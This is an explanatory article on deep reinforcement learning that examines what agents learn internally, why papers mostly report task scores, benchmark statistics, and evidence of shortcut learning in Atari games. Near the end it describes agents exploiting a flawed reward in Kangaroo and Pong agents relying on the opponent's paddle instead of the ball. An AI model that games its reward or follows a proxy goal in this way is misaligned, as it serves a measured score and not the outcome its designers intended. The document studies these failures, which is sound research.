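# Reporting what deep reinforcement learning agents learn internally

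## Deep reinforcement learning and the representations it learns

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to choose actions by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) define it by two features. The system maximises long-term reward, and a deep network learns the representations it uses, which designers wrote by hand in older systems. It is much harder to find out what the network has learned about its surroundings, and how much of that it uses when it acts, than to count its rewards.

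Researchers have combined reinforcement learning with neural networks since at least the early 1990s, when a program called TD-Gammon learned backgammon. The combination gave poor results on most other problems until Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single network design on seven video games, using only the screen images as input. Their agents beat a human expert at three of the games.

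### The loop, the policy and the return

An agent (the trained network) interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next observation. Nobody supplies the correct action, so the agent has to try different ones. Its choices also determine what it observes next, so an agent that settles on one route learns only about what lies along it.

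The agent's policy, written π, is the mapping from observations (or their history) to action probabilities. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the randomness in the agent's choices and in the environment.

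Suppose an agent plays three-step episodes with γ = 0.9. In eight episodes out of ten, it collects rewards of 1, 0 and 5, for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05. In the other two, it misses the last reward and gets 1, 0 and 0, for a return of 1. The expected discounted return is 0.8 × 5.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.24. Without discounting, the expected return would be 5.

Papers on Atari games typically train agents on discounted rewards but report undiscounted ones, as Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. Most Atari agents also train on rewards clipped to lie between −1 and 1, so a gain of 1,000 points counts the same in training as a gain of 1. The task score, which papers report as performance, therefore differs from what the agent learned to maximise.

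A value function gives the expected return from a given point onwards. V(s) is the value of a situation s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there and following the policy afterwards. In the example, V is 4.24 at the start and 0.8 × 5 = 4 just before the last step, when the reward of 5 is still undecided. Some agents learn Q and take the action with the highest value. Others learn the policy directly, and "actor-critic" agents learn a policy and a value function together.

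Atari games are one of two families of environment that recur in research on what such agents learn. These are games for the Atari 2600 console, such as Breakout and Pong, which researchers run on an emulator. Some agents now exceed human scores after less than two hours of play. Castro still recommends the games for studying how agents work, although many researchers regard them as a saturated benchmark.

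Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable, which makes the game a natural test of planning.

### From an Atari frame to an action

An Atari screen is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The agent in *Beyond Softmax* (2025) follows a standard recipe. Its preprocessing code converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks it with the three previous observations, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. Under the usual settings the agent acts on every fourth frame, so the stack covers about a quarter of a second of play. The network's input is 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers.

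Three convolutional layers come next. Each slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input, computes a weighted sum at each position, and sets negative sums to zero. The first layer applies 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels in steps of 4, which gives 32 maps of 20 by 20 numbers. The second and third layers apply 64 filters each, which gives 64 maps of 9 by 9 and then 64 maps of 7 by 7. The 3,136 numbers in the third layer's maps feed a layer of 512 units, each of which computes its own weighted sum of all of them. The outputs of these four layers are the network's hidden activations.

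Two small output layers, or heads, finish the path. The value head turns the 512 numbers into one, an estimate of V. The policy head computes a score z for each action, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

With four actions and scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, and the agent picks an action at random according to them. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the early Atari work used the same design for every game, but that a network trained on one game could not play another well. What the 512 units respond to depends on the training.

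Researchers disagree about which part of the network is "the representation". In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) say that the first layers produce the representation and the last ones turn it into action values. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the final layer the natural candidate, since the outputs are weighted sums of its activations, but studies an earlier layer because its patterns were the most visually compelling. Machine learning researchers commonly use "representation" more broadly, to mean the pattern of hidden activations that a network produces for an input, viewed as carrying information about that input. Every layer has a representation in this sense, so a claim about an agent's representation is incomplete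 unless the layer is specified.

Carrying information is a weak requirement for a representation. The raw pixels already contain everything the current screen can show, and later layers can only discard or rearrange it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate three things people mean by "representation": a state that carries information, a state that carries it in a form later stages could use, and a state that later stages do use. The output of the retina, for example, meets the first definition but not the second, because it carries the identity of the object in view in a form that needs much more processing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts a stricter definition, under which a state represents a feature only if it also plays a mechanistic role in the system's behaviour.

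The Atari network's activations can carry a lot of information that its policy doesn't use. With four actions, the policy head computes only four weighted sums of the 512 activations, so the activations can vary in hundreds of independent directions without changing any action's probability. The value head, which shares the same 512 units, may use some of that variation, and some may go unused.

### Memory, language models and robots

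Four stacked frames give an agent a very short memory. A recurrent agent can remember for longer because one of its layers receives its own previous activations along with the new observation, so information can persist for many steps. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added 256 recurrent units called LSTM cells after the last hidden layer of their Atari network. An agent needs memory in a gridworld (a small world of square cells) from *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), where it has to fetch a key and pass through a door, and the current observation doesn't show whether it has already taken the key. An agent can also store information outside its network. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained a network that had no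 recurrent layer and so couldn't carry activations from one step to the next. Its task was a maze where the floor tile at the start marks the correct exit. The agent learned to walk along one wall or the other depending on the tile, so its position recorded which exit was correct.

Language models and robot policies trained with reinforcement learning have the same parts. For a language model, the observation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is a softmax over the vocabulary. The reward often arrives only when the answer is complete. For a robot, the observations are typically camera images and joint positions, and the actions are motor commands. In both cases, layers of hidden activations lie between the observation and the action.

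### Four claims about one agent

Statements about what an agent "has learned" often run together four different claims:

1. The agent scores well.
2. Its activations contain information X.
3. Its actions depend on X.
4. It will behave in a given way when conditions change.

Each can be true while the next is false, and a seven-cell corridor from *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) is enough to show this. The cells are numbered 0 to 6, with a key at the left end and a door beyond the right end. The agent starts in cell 2, observes its cell number and whether it holds the key, and moves left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 for each step. The best route is left to the key, then right to the door. Let X be the fact that the agent holds the key.

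On this route the agent passes through cells 1 and 2 twice, first without the key and then with it, so it needs X to choose a direction there. From cell 3 onwards it always has the key. A network could have hidden units that respond to the key in cells 0 to 2 and ignore it everywhere else. Its score would be perfect, even though its activations in cell 6 would be identical with and without the key and so contain no information about it.

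Training does little to prevent this. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) attribute it to policy confounding, in which the agent's own policy makes its location a reliable sign of whether it holds the key. They show that a representation that only has to work along the agent's usual paths never needs more variables than one that has to work everywhere, and sometimes needs fewer. Counterexamples also become rarer as the agent improves. Suau calculates that an agent moving at random holds the key on 83% of its visits to cell 6, compared with 99.9% for an agent that picks the best action nine times out of ten.

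Next, we add one hidden unit that copies the key indicator in every cell, and set the weight from that unit to the policy head to zero. A probe, a small model trained to predict a property from activations, would now recover X in cell 6 without error, but the agent would still walk right with or without the key. Such a unit could easily survive training because it helps the value head in cells 1 and 2, where an agent that already holds the key is closer to its reward. The reverse cannot happen in this network, because changing only the key indicator can't change the action probabilities without also changing the activations in between.

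A third network moves the agent right whenever it holds the key and left whenever it does not, so its actions depend on X in every cell. If the agent starts in cell 6 without the key, it walks back, fetches the key and opens the door. But if the key is moved to cell 4 and the agent starts in cell 2 as usual, it fails. It goes left and reaches cell 0 without a key, which never happened in training, then keeps pushing against the wall because the network follows the same rule there. A network that turned the agent round in cell 0 would also fail, since its trained response in cell 1 without a key is to go left again. The claim that the agent "will find the key and open the door" is therefore true under the first change of conditions and false under the second, so it means little until someone specifies the change.

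Trained networks show some of the same gaps. Suau trained agents on the corridor with ten seeds (independent training runs), using two learning signals. Agents that learned from raw action values did well from the usual start but badly from cell 6. Agents that learned from the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, did well from both. The first group's action probabilities also depended less on whether the agent had the key. This comparison covers only actions, so it doesn't establish whether the weaker agents' activations still encoded the key. The corridor was built to expose this failure, so the result is evidence that the gap can occur in practice, but not of how often it does.

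Déletang and colleagues found a similar gap where X is whether the door is already open. They trained one agent on rooms with open and closed doors and another on rooms with closed doors only. The agents collected the reward at similar rates, with probability 0.977 for the first and 0.991 for the second. When the experimenters set the door to open, making the key unnecessary, the first agent picked up the key about half the time (0.513) and the second almost always (0.996). The second agent still reaches the reward after its detour for the key, so its success rate doesn't show that it ignores whether the door is open.

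## Why most papers report the task score alone

Déletang and colleagues discovered their agent's needless detour by opening the door themselves and counting how often the agent still fetched the key. Most papers on deep reinforcement learning include no such test. Their main experiment is a benchmark that compares a new algorithm's average return with that of older ones on a group of standard environments.

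### What the papers contain

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) give the best count of this practice in *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking. They searched the 2022 proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, for papers with reinforcement learning in the title or keywords. They found 188, excluded those whose main contribution was theoretical, and recorded which of four kinds of experiment appeared in the remaining 144. A paper could include more than one kind.

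| Kind of experiment | Papers | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking: comparing the performance of two or more methods | 131 | 91% |
| Ablation: changing settings or removing components to see how performance responds | 73 | 51% |
| Qualitative illustrations or examples | 49 | 34% |
| Scientific testing: experiments on how an algorithm works | 51 | 35% |

None of these categories is specific to analysis of representations. A study of the features a network has learned would fall under scientific testing, since Jordan and colleagues give it as an example, and a picture of activations might count as a qualitative illustration. But scientific testing also includes a lot of work that doesn't examine a network's internals. In their own demonstration, Jordan and colleagues use agents without neural networks in a small four-room gridworld. They measure how far each learned policy falls short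 of the best achievable one across every cell, including cells the agent seldom visits. The share of papers that analyse representations could therefore be well below 35%, though no survey seems to measure it directly.

Complaints about the practice predate this count. In *Aethra*, a master's thesis at the University of Magdeburg, Le (2020) objected that most recent publications gave average scores and no insight into agents' internal representations. Le cited six papers that reported average Atari scores and four that relied on learning curves, and regretted that researchers had not followed up the cluster plot of activations in the 2015 paper on the deep Q-network (DQN) for Atari. Ten papers Le selected can't show what most papers do, but the later survey makes the complaint believable.

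The habit extends even to research whose purpose is to improve representations. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 review, says reward during training is the most popular way to evaluate representation-learning methods. In robotics, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) notes that researchers have done relatively little to interpret the networks that control robots.

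### Why the score became the default

Nobody seems to have asked authors why they leave internal analysis out, so any account of the causes has to rely on indirect evidence.

The theory of reinforcement learning defines success as return. Its standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The agent appears only as a policy π, and its expected return J(π) depends on nothing else about the agent. Two networks with the same policy therefore count as the same solution, however different their activations are.

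Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call this focus the "environment spotlight". They point out that researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. They argue that most concepts about agents are missing from the field's experiments because they lie outside its basic mathematical language. They also criticise the habit of treating learning as a search that stops once the agent has found a solution. This habit probably has a similar effect, since the obvious thing to ask about a finished solution is how good it is. Abel and colleagues want the study of agents to balance the study of environments and behaviour, not replace it. Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no data on whether a standard model of an agent would change what researchers report.

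Return also lets researchers compare algorithms that have little else in common. One agent may learn action values, another a policy, and a third a model of the environment that it uses for planning. Their hidden layers may not correspond, but each agent gets a score. Even two agents that run the same algorithm pursue different objectives if their discount factors differ. Castro notes that it isn't clear which resulting policy is better, but researchers can still rank them by undiscounted return.

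To average over several games, researchers have to put the scores on one scale. On Atari they usually subtract a random agent's score from the agent's score and divide by the gap between the random agent's score and a human tester's, so that 0 means random play and 1 means human play. If random play scores 100 points and the human scores 1,100, an agent with 600 points has a normalised score of 0.5.

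In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) warn about averaging ratios of scores, because the choice of reference can change the ranking. Suppose algorithm A scores 1 and 10 on two games, and algorithm B scores 2 and 5. Relative to A, B averages (2/1 + 5/10)/2 = 1.25 and beats A's 1. Relative to B, A averages (1/2 + 10/5)/2 = 1.25 and beats B's 1. Their alternative replaces each score with the share of reference runs that it equals or exceeds, and uses a weighted mixture of all the algorithms as the reference. Return therefore doesn't automatically provide a neutral scale, but researchers have identified the problem and proposed ways to fix it.

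Incentives are another likely cause. In *Position*, a paper about claims to the "state of the art" in machine learning, Oh (2026) searched the abstracts of accepted conference papers for that phrase. It appeared in 24.68% of NeurIPS abstracts in 2022 and 27.72% in 2025, and in more than 40% of abstracts at a leading computer vision conference every year from 2021 to 2025. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) looked for ten research values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They found that AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Understanding was also among the ten values, but they don't single it out for those subfields.

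Neither study looks at reinforcement learning separately. Oh's figures also cover only accepted papers. Without the same count for rejected papers, they can't show that claiming state-of-the-art results helps a paper get accepted.

However, the organisers of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, told reviewers for 2026 that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not by itself a reason to reject a paper. They supplied two model reviews of reinforcement learning papers. In the favourable one, the reviewer asks for performance curves in more environments and for the effect of one parameter on the gains. In the unfavourable one, the reviewer complains that the paper has too few runs and no experiment showing that the problem it addresses is real, and rejects a claim about the learned representation because the results don't support it. Neither reviewer asks for internal analysis where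 the paper makes no claim about the agent's internals. This guidance shows what the organisers want, but reviewers may behave differently.

Compute is a more concrete constraint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that 3 to 10 training runs per task were common. It estimated that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of training on a GPU. A research group that uses its compute this way has little left for other experiments.

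But limited compute explains why papers use few seeds better than it explains why they omit internal analysis. Once training has finished, recording a network's activations only requires running it, which takes far less compute than training another one. Jordan and colleagues also argue that researchers can run informative experiments on any budget. A researcher who has enough compute for only one training run can save its state partway, switch the exploration method, train briefly, measure the effect, and return to the saved state to try another method. Researchers' time may be scarcer than compute, though this is conjecture.

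Measures of what a network represents also lack an agreed scale. A probe might recover the ball's position with 95% accuracy from one agent and 90% from another, but it would be unclear how much the difference affects return, if at all. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent can score well on representation metrics, or have representations that people find easy to interpret, without having a good policy. An author who wants to show that a new algorithm is better therefore gains little from reporting such a metric.

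Many internal measures also require the true state of the game. To train a probe for whether the agent holds a key, a researcher needs the correct answer for every observation, which is easy to get from a gridworld program but not from a robot's camera. This probably deters some researchers, although there seems to be no evidence of how many. The true state is easier to get for Atari games than it used to be, because OCAtari, which Castro lists among useful extensions, represents the games as objects as well as pixels.

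Finally, researchers disagree about how valuable these methods are. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) cites a 2026 critique of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a network's behaviour. According to the critique, the field has no criteria for judging whether its findings are useful in practice, and few findings have led to better performance. The paper adds that existing work on sequential decisions covers only toy environments or static settings. These doubts give reviewers a reason not to demand internal analysis, but it is harder to tell whether they have kept authors from trying it. Lack of practical use is also a weak objection when the aim is to find out what an agent has learned.

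### How researchers made the score more reliable

Relying on the score has become easier to justify because researchers have found several of its faults and developed remedies. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows about two hours of play per game. They then drew small samples from those runs to simulate the results a typical paper would report. The median scores varied so much that one published ranking of two algorithms may have been backwards. For another algorithm, using 5 runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over a rival.

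They recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean. To calculate it, a researcher pools the normalised scores from all runs, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Here are eight invented scores, one from each of eight games:

0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.2, 1.3, 7.6

The mean is 12.0/8 = 1.5, well above human level, although the agent beat the human on only three games. The median is 0.6, halfway between the two middle scores. For the interquartile mean, we drop the two lowest scores (0.1 and 0.2) and the two highest (1.3 and 7.6) and average the rest, which gives (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 1.2)/4 = 0.7.

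If the best score had been 1.6 instead of 7.6, the mean would have halved to 0.75, but the interquartile mean would have stayed at 0.7. If the agent had scored 0 instead of 0.4 on the third game, the median would have stayed at 0.6, but the interquartile mean would have fallen to 0.65. The interquartile mean is less affected by outliers than the mean and uses more of the data than the median, so it varies less from one small set of runs to the next.

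Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting every such figure with an interval, calculated by bootstrapping. The researcher redraws the runs at random, separately for each game, so that some runs may appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the interquartile mean. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This method needs several runs per game, because with only one, as in the invented example, every redraw would be identical and the interval would have no width.

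The interquartile mean does not reflect how low the worst quarter of scores are, which is a serious drawback for anyone worried about failures. The agent in the example could have scored 0 on its two worst games without changing the result. Jordan and colleagues use the ordinary mean partly because they want the measure to include the lower tail. Agarwal and colleagues partly address the problem by recommending a plot of the whole distribution of scores alongside the summary figure.

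Their tools also exposed weak claims in published work. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were claimed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of games for testing generalisation, several new algorithms had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game. The advice has since become fairly standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, calls a result from one seed an anecdote and recommends bootstrap intervals for skewed scores. Conference checklists now include a question about error bars.

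The best argument for the score is probably that it lets researchers find and correct errors. Agarwal and colleagues could re-examine other people's results because every paper on a benchmark reported much the same quantity, and they didn't need to agree with anyone about what an agent "knows". Claims about representations have no such shared measure, so mistakes in them are harder to catch.

### What a reliable score costs

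Jordan and colleagues tested how many seeds a trustworthy comparison needs. They used eight standard algorithms and fourteen classic environments that take very little compute to run, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They ran each pairing about 334,000 times to measure its performance almost exactly. Then they drew 1,000 smaller datasets at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked how often the 95% bootstrap intervals missed the true values.

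When they weighted every environment equally, they concluded that the intervals needed at least 100 seeds per pairing to be reliable, though the caption to one of their graphs gives 50 for the same setting. Highly cited papers often use 1, 3 or 5 seeds. Even at 100 seeds, the average interval was about 0.15 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, so the best algorithm could still be impossible to identify. They estimate that identifying it can take hundreds or thousands of seeds when the leading algorithms perform similarly.

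These requirements are hard to meet outside small environments. If five runs on each Atari game take 1,000 GPU-days, 100 runs per game would take 20,000, or about 55 years on a single GPU.

Agarwal and colleagues gave a lower estimate, finding that bootstrap intervals worked well with as few as 10 runs per game on Atari 100k. The estimates differ partly because Jordan and colleagues used a harder test. They required the intervals for the means of all eight algorithms to be correct at once, whereas Agarwal and colleagues checked the interval for one algorithm's median or interquartile mean, using runs from 26 games.

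The size of the claimed gain matters as well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models with reinforcement learning, works out the number of seeds needed to detect a given gain. The standard formula, for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of seeds for each method, σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and Δ is the true difference. With σ = 0.05, a gain of 5 percentage points requires 16 seeds, 3 points requires 44, and 2 points requires 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds required.

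*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, gives some reason to stop earlier. It ran 20 seeds on eight environments and measured how far the 95% interval extended on either side of the mean. That distance fell from about 90% of the mean with 2 seeds to 40% with 3 and 22% with 5, and the paper concludes that further seeds help little on most tasks. It still used ten for its main results, which left the distance at about 30% on the hardest tasks. Five seeds may be enough to show that one method works and another fails, but not to support a claim that one method is 5% better.

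A paper that reports a small gain from five seeds therefore gives weak evidence even about performance. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should soften their claims about rankings and add experiments on how their algorithms work. A claim about one particular trained agent doesn't need several seeds, but a claim that one algorithm produces different representations from another still needs several seeds for each, because a difference between two networks might be an accident of training.

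### Has performance crowded out understanding?

Castro, who co-authored the reforms with Agarwal, argued in 2025 that better statistics are not enough. Few people study Atari just to build agents that play it well. They hope their methods will work on other problems, and Castro thinks this requires knowing how and why an agent performs as it does. But superhuman scores have encouraged researchers to demonstrate performance, often at the expense of studying how agents learn. This focus risks producing methods that fit the benchmark too closely, and it devalues work that improves understanding without raising the score.

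Much of Castro's evidence concerns how fragile the scores are. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN, using five seeds per game, and found that their ranking could change dramatically with the choice of games. Settings that papers seldom discuss also matter. In some Atari games the player has several lives, and ending the training episode whenever the agent loses one can change its performance considerably. Two popular libraries do this by default and two others don't. Researchers also announced that a new method had beaten Rainbow on Atari 100k, but others then showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger.

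These examples are good evidence that a higher score may reflect the choice of games or settings more than the idea a paper is promoting. They don't establish that the focus on performance has reduced work on understanding, which is a claim about change over time, and the NeurIPS survey covers only a single year. Papers can also do both. Of the 144 papers in the survey, 131 had benchmarks and 51 had experiments on how an algorithm works, so at least 38 had both.

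Castro's argument is also mainly about understanding algorithms rather than representations: how algorithms learn, how sensitive they are to their settings, and when they will work elsewhere. The formal recommendations ask authors to state their discount factors, justify the length of training, separate the games used for tuning from those used for evaluation, and analyse games individually, none of which requires recording hidden activations.

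Nobody seems to have published a reply to Castro. Castro anticipates the objection that the success of language models has made video games irrelevant to research, and answers that those models rest on decades of academic work that nobody undertook with them in mind. A more damaging objection would be that researchers can improve transfer without understanding it, by testing on many more environments and keeping whatever works. Castro observes that most successful real-world applications have needed a team of reinforcement learning experts, which suggests that benchmark scores alone have not made the methods easy to transfer. This doesn't show that understanding agents better would make transfer easier, and nobody appears to have compared the two approaches directly.

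## What the task score leaves undetermined

More seeds and better intervals make a task score more precise, but even an exact score would not show what the agent responds to. Two agents can get the same return by relying on different features of the screen. The best-documented case is Pong, where agents that seemed to follow the ball turned out to depend on the opponent's paddle.

### The argument

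Suppose that a policy "reads" a cue if changing that cue alone changes its action probabilities. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A task score averages return over the situations that come up in testing, which are usually of the same kind as in training.
2. If two cues agree in nearly all of those situations, a policy that reads one earns nearly the same return as a policy that reads the other.
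3. Where the cues disagree, the two policies act differently, and their returns can be far apart.
4. The task score therefore can't show which cue an agent reads.

The table gives invented figures for two policies in a bat-and-ball game. One moves its paddle to the height of the ball, and the other moves it to the height of the opponent's paddle.

| Share of balls the agent returns (invented) | Opponent follows the ball | Opponent stands still |
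|---|---|---|
| Policy that reads the ball | 95% | 95% |
| Policy that reads the opponent's paddle | 95% | 10% |

If the opponent stands still in one test rally out of 1,000, the policies return 95% and 94.9% of balls on average. If it stands still in half the rallies, the averages are 95% and 52.5%.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a version of this argument in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call each configuration of an environment a level and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A proxy goal is a second reward function that favours the same behaviour as the true one in most training levels. In the remaining share α of levels, a policy that is optimal for the proxy can fall short of the best true return by more than some amount C. After training, the share of these levels rises to β.

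A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the first kind of level and at most 1 in the second, so its average loss in training is at most α. After training, it can lose more than β × C. With invented values of α = 0.001, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the loss is at most 0.001 in training and can be more than 0.45 afterwards. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, detecting a difference of 0.001 requires about 39,000 seeds per method by the usual formula, and detecting it still wouldn't identify the cue.

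Premise 2 needs a limit on how much an agent can lose in the rare situations, and the theorem sets one by scaling the returns. Without one, an agent could lose 10,000 points in one episode out of 1,000, which would lower its average by 10, and that might be easy to notice. The conclusion also applies only to scores from the usual environment. A test in which the cues often disagree can distinguish the two policies. Whether such tests make it unnecessary to look inside the network is a separate question.

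The theorem shows that a policy can pursue the proxy and still score almost perfectly, but finding out how likely training is to produce such a policy requires evidence from trained agents.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent moves one paddle up and down against a computer-controlled opponent. The first side to 21 points wins, so the return runs from −21 to 21. The opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent could therefore place its own paddle well by copying the opponent's.

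They found this shortcut (a cue that accompanies success in training but fails when conditions change) while inspecting an agent they had designed to be readable. The agent receives a list of objects and their positions, calculates relations such as distances, and chooses an action with a decision tree, so a person can trace each choice. In the Pong situation they examined, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

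They then looked for the same shortcut in ordinary agents that see only pixels, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that learns the policy directly. When the experimenters made the opponent invisible but let it play on as before, both these agents and the readable ones fell to the level of random play. DQN agents dropped in much the same way. Yet importance maps for the PPO agents, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents tracked the ball and aimed past the opponent.

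Delfosse and colleagues also trained readable agents whose inputs left out the opponent. These averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for the readable agents that could see it. The gap is far smaller than the spread between runs, which was nearly 2 points, even though one group depended on the opponent's paddle and the other could not read it. This comes close to demonstrating premise 2 directly. The agents trained without the opponent also played well when it was invisible, so the ball alone is enough to play the game.

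Hiding the opponent is a crude test, however, because a screen with one paddle never appears in training and a network might fail on it for reasons unrelated to copying. A better test keeps the opponent visible but freezes it whenever the ball travels towards the agent, when the agent has to decide where to move. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on six pixel-based agents. C51, M-DQN and i-DQN are later variants of DQN, and IMPALA is an actor-critic agent designed for training on many machines.

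| Player | Usual Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Human novices | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

Against the still opponent, five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA had the second-lowest score in the usual game but by far the highest against the still opponent, so the ranking in the usual game would have been a poor guide to which agent could cope. Two other PPO agents, whose input images showed only the game's objects, both dropped to 12, from 18 and 19. Pong agents therefore commonly, but not inevitably, depend on the opponent's paddle.

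It is unclear why IMPALA held up. Blüml and colleagues credit its training method, including the way it corrects for slightly outdated experience, but they didn't test this. IMPALA's network also differs from the standard one. They describe the PPO agents as using the standard network in the main text but an IMPALA-style one in the appendix, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the network from that of the training method.

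These experiments show that most of the agents need the opponent to move as usual, but not that the pixel-based agents ignore the ball. An agent could use both cues and fail when either becomes misleading. Neither paper reports a test in which the opponent behaves normally and only the ball changes.

### Making the games easier

The still opponent comes from HackAtari, a suite of more than 224 task variations that Blüml and colleagues built for more than 33 Atari games. A task variation is a controlled change to the training environment, used only for testing. Because the games' source code isn't publicly available, HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory during play. It can recolour objects, remove enemies or stop cars. The experiments cover 17 games and 32 variations (30 in one passage), and all the agents had trained only on the original games.

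Earlier tests of this kind often made games harder, so a drop in an agent's score could simply reflect the added difficulty, which might have lowered a person's score too. Simplified games are meant to rule out that explanation. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. One variation stops all the cars, which makes crossing trivial for anyone who understands the game. DQN's score fell from 27 crossings to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8, while human players improved from 18 to 36.

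The human scores come from an online study of 15 games with one variation each. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. The paper's main text gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants. The appendix supports 128, the number left after exclusions from the 160 people who completed the study. Scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly on Bank Heist, and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze.

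This is good evidence that most of the changes don't make the games harder for people, but every participant played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The intervals are also wide, because about eight or nine people played each game. And participants learned from the Freeway instructions that the cars had stopped, a hint that no agent received.

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play in each version and calculate the relative change:

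change = [(variation score − random) − (original score − random)] / |original score − random|

In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 both in the usual game and against a still opponent. PPO beats that score by 38.6 points in the usual game and by 5.6 against the still opponent, so its margin over random play falls by about 85%. IMPALA's margin falls by about 10%.

Across the 15 games in the human study, IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, yet it lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. The published scores support this count. Bowling counts as a loss even though IMPALA's raw score rises from 45 to 62, because random play scores about 90 on the variation.

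Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the count can't be used to estimate how often agents rely on shortcuts. Applying their measure to the other 17 variations gives IMPALA a loss of more than half on 6 of them. Half of all 32 variations therefore caused a loss that large, and even the full set isn't a random sample of possible changes.

A large drop in score can come from a flawed reward rather than a misleading cue. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb up to her captive joey. Delfosse and colleagues had already pointed out that punching monkeys on the lowest floor earns more points than rescuing the joey. When HackAtari removed the monkeys and other dangers, all six agents scored close to zero. They had learned a strategy that the reward favoured, and the change removed its source of points. The agents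 failed to do what the game's designers intended, but a flawed reward explains this at least as well as a shortcut does.

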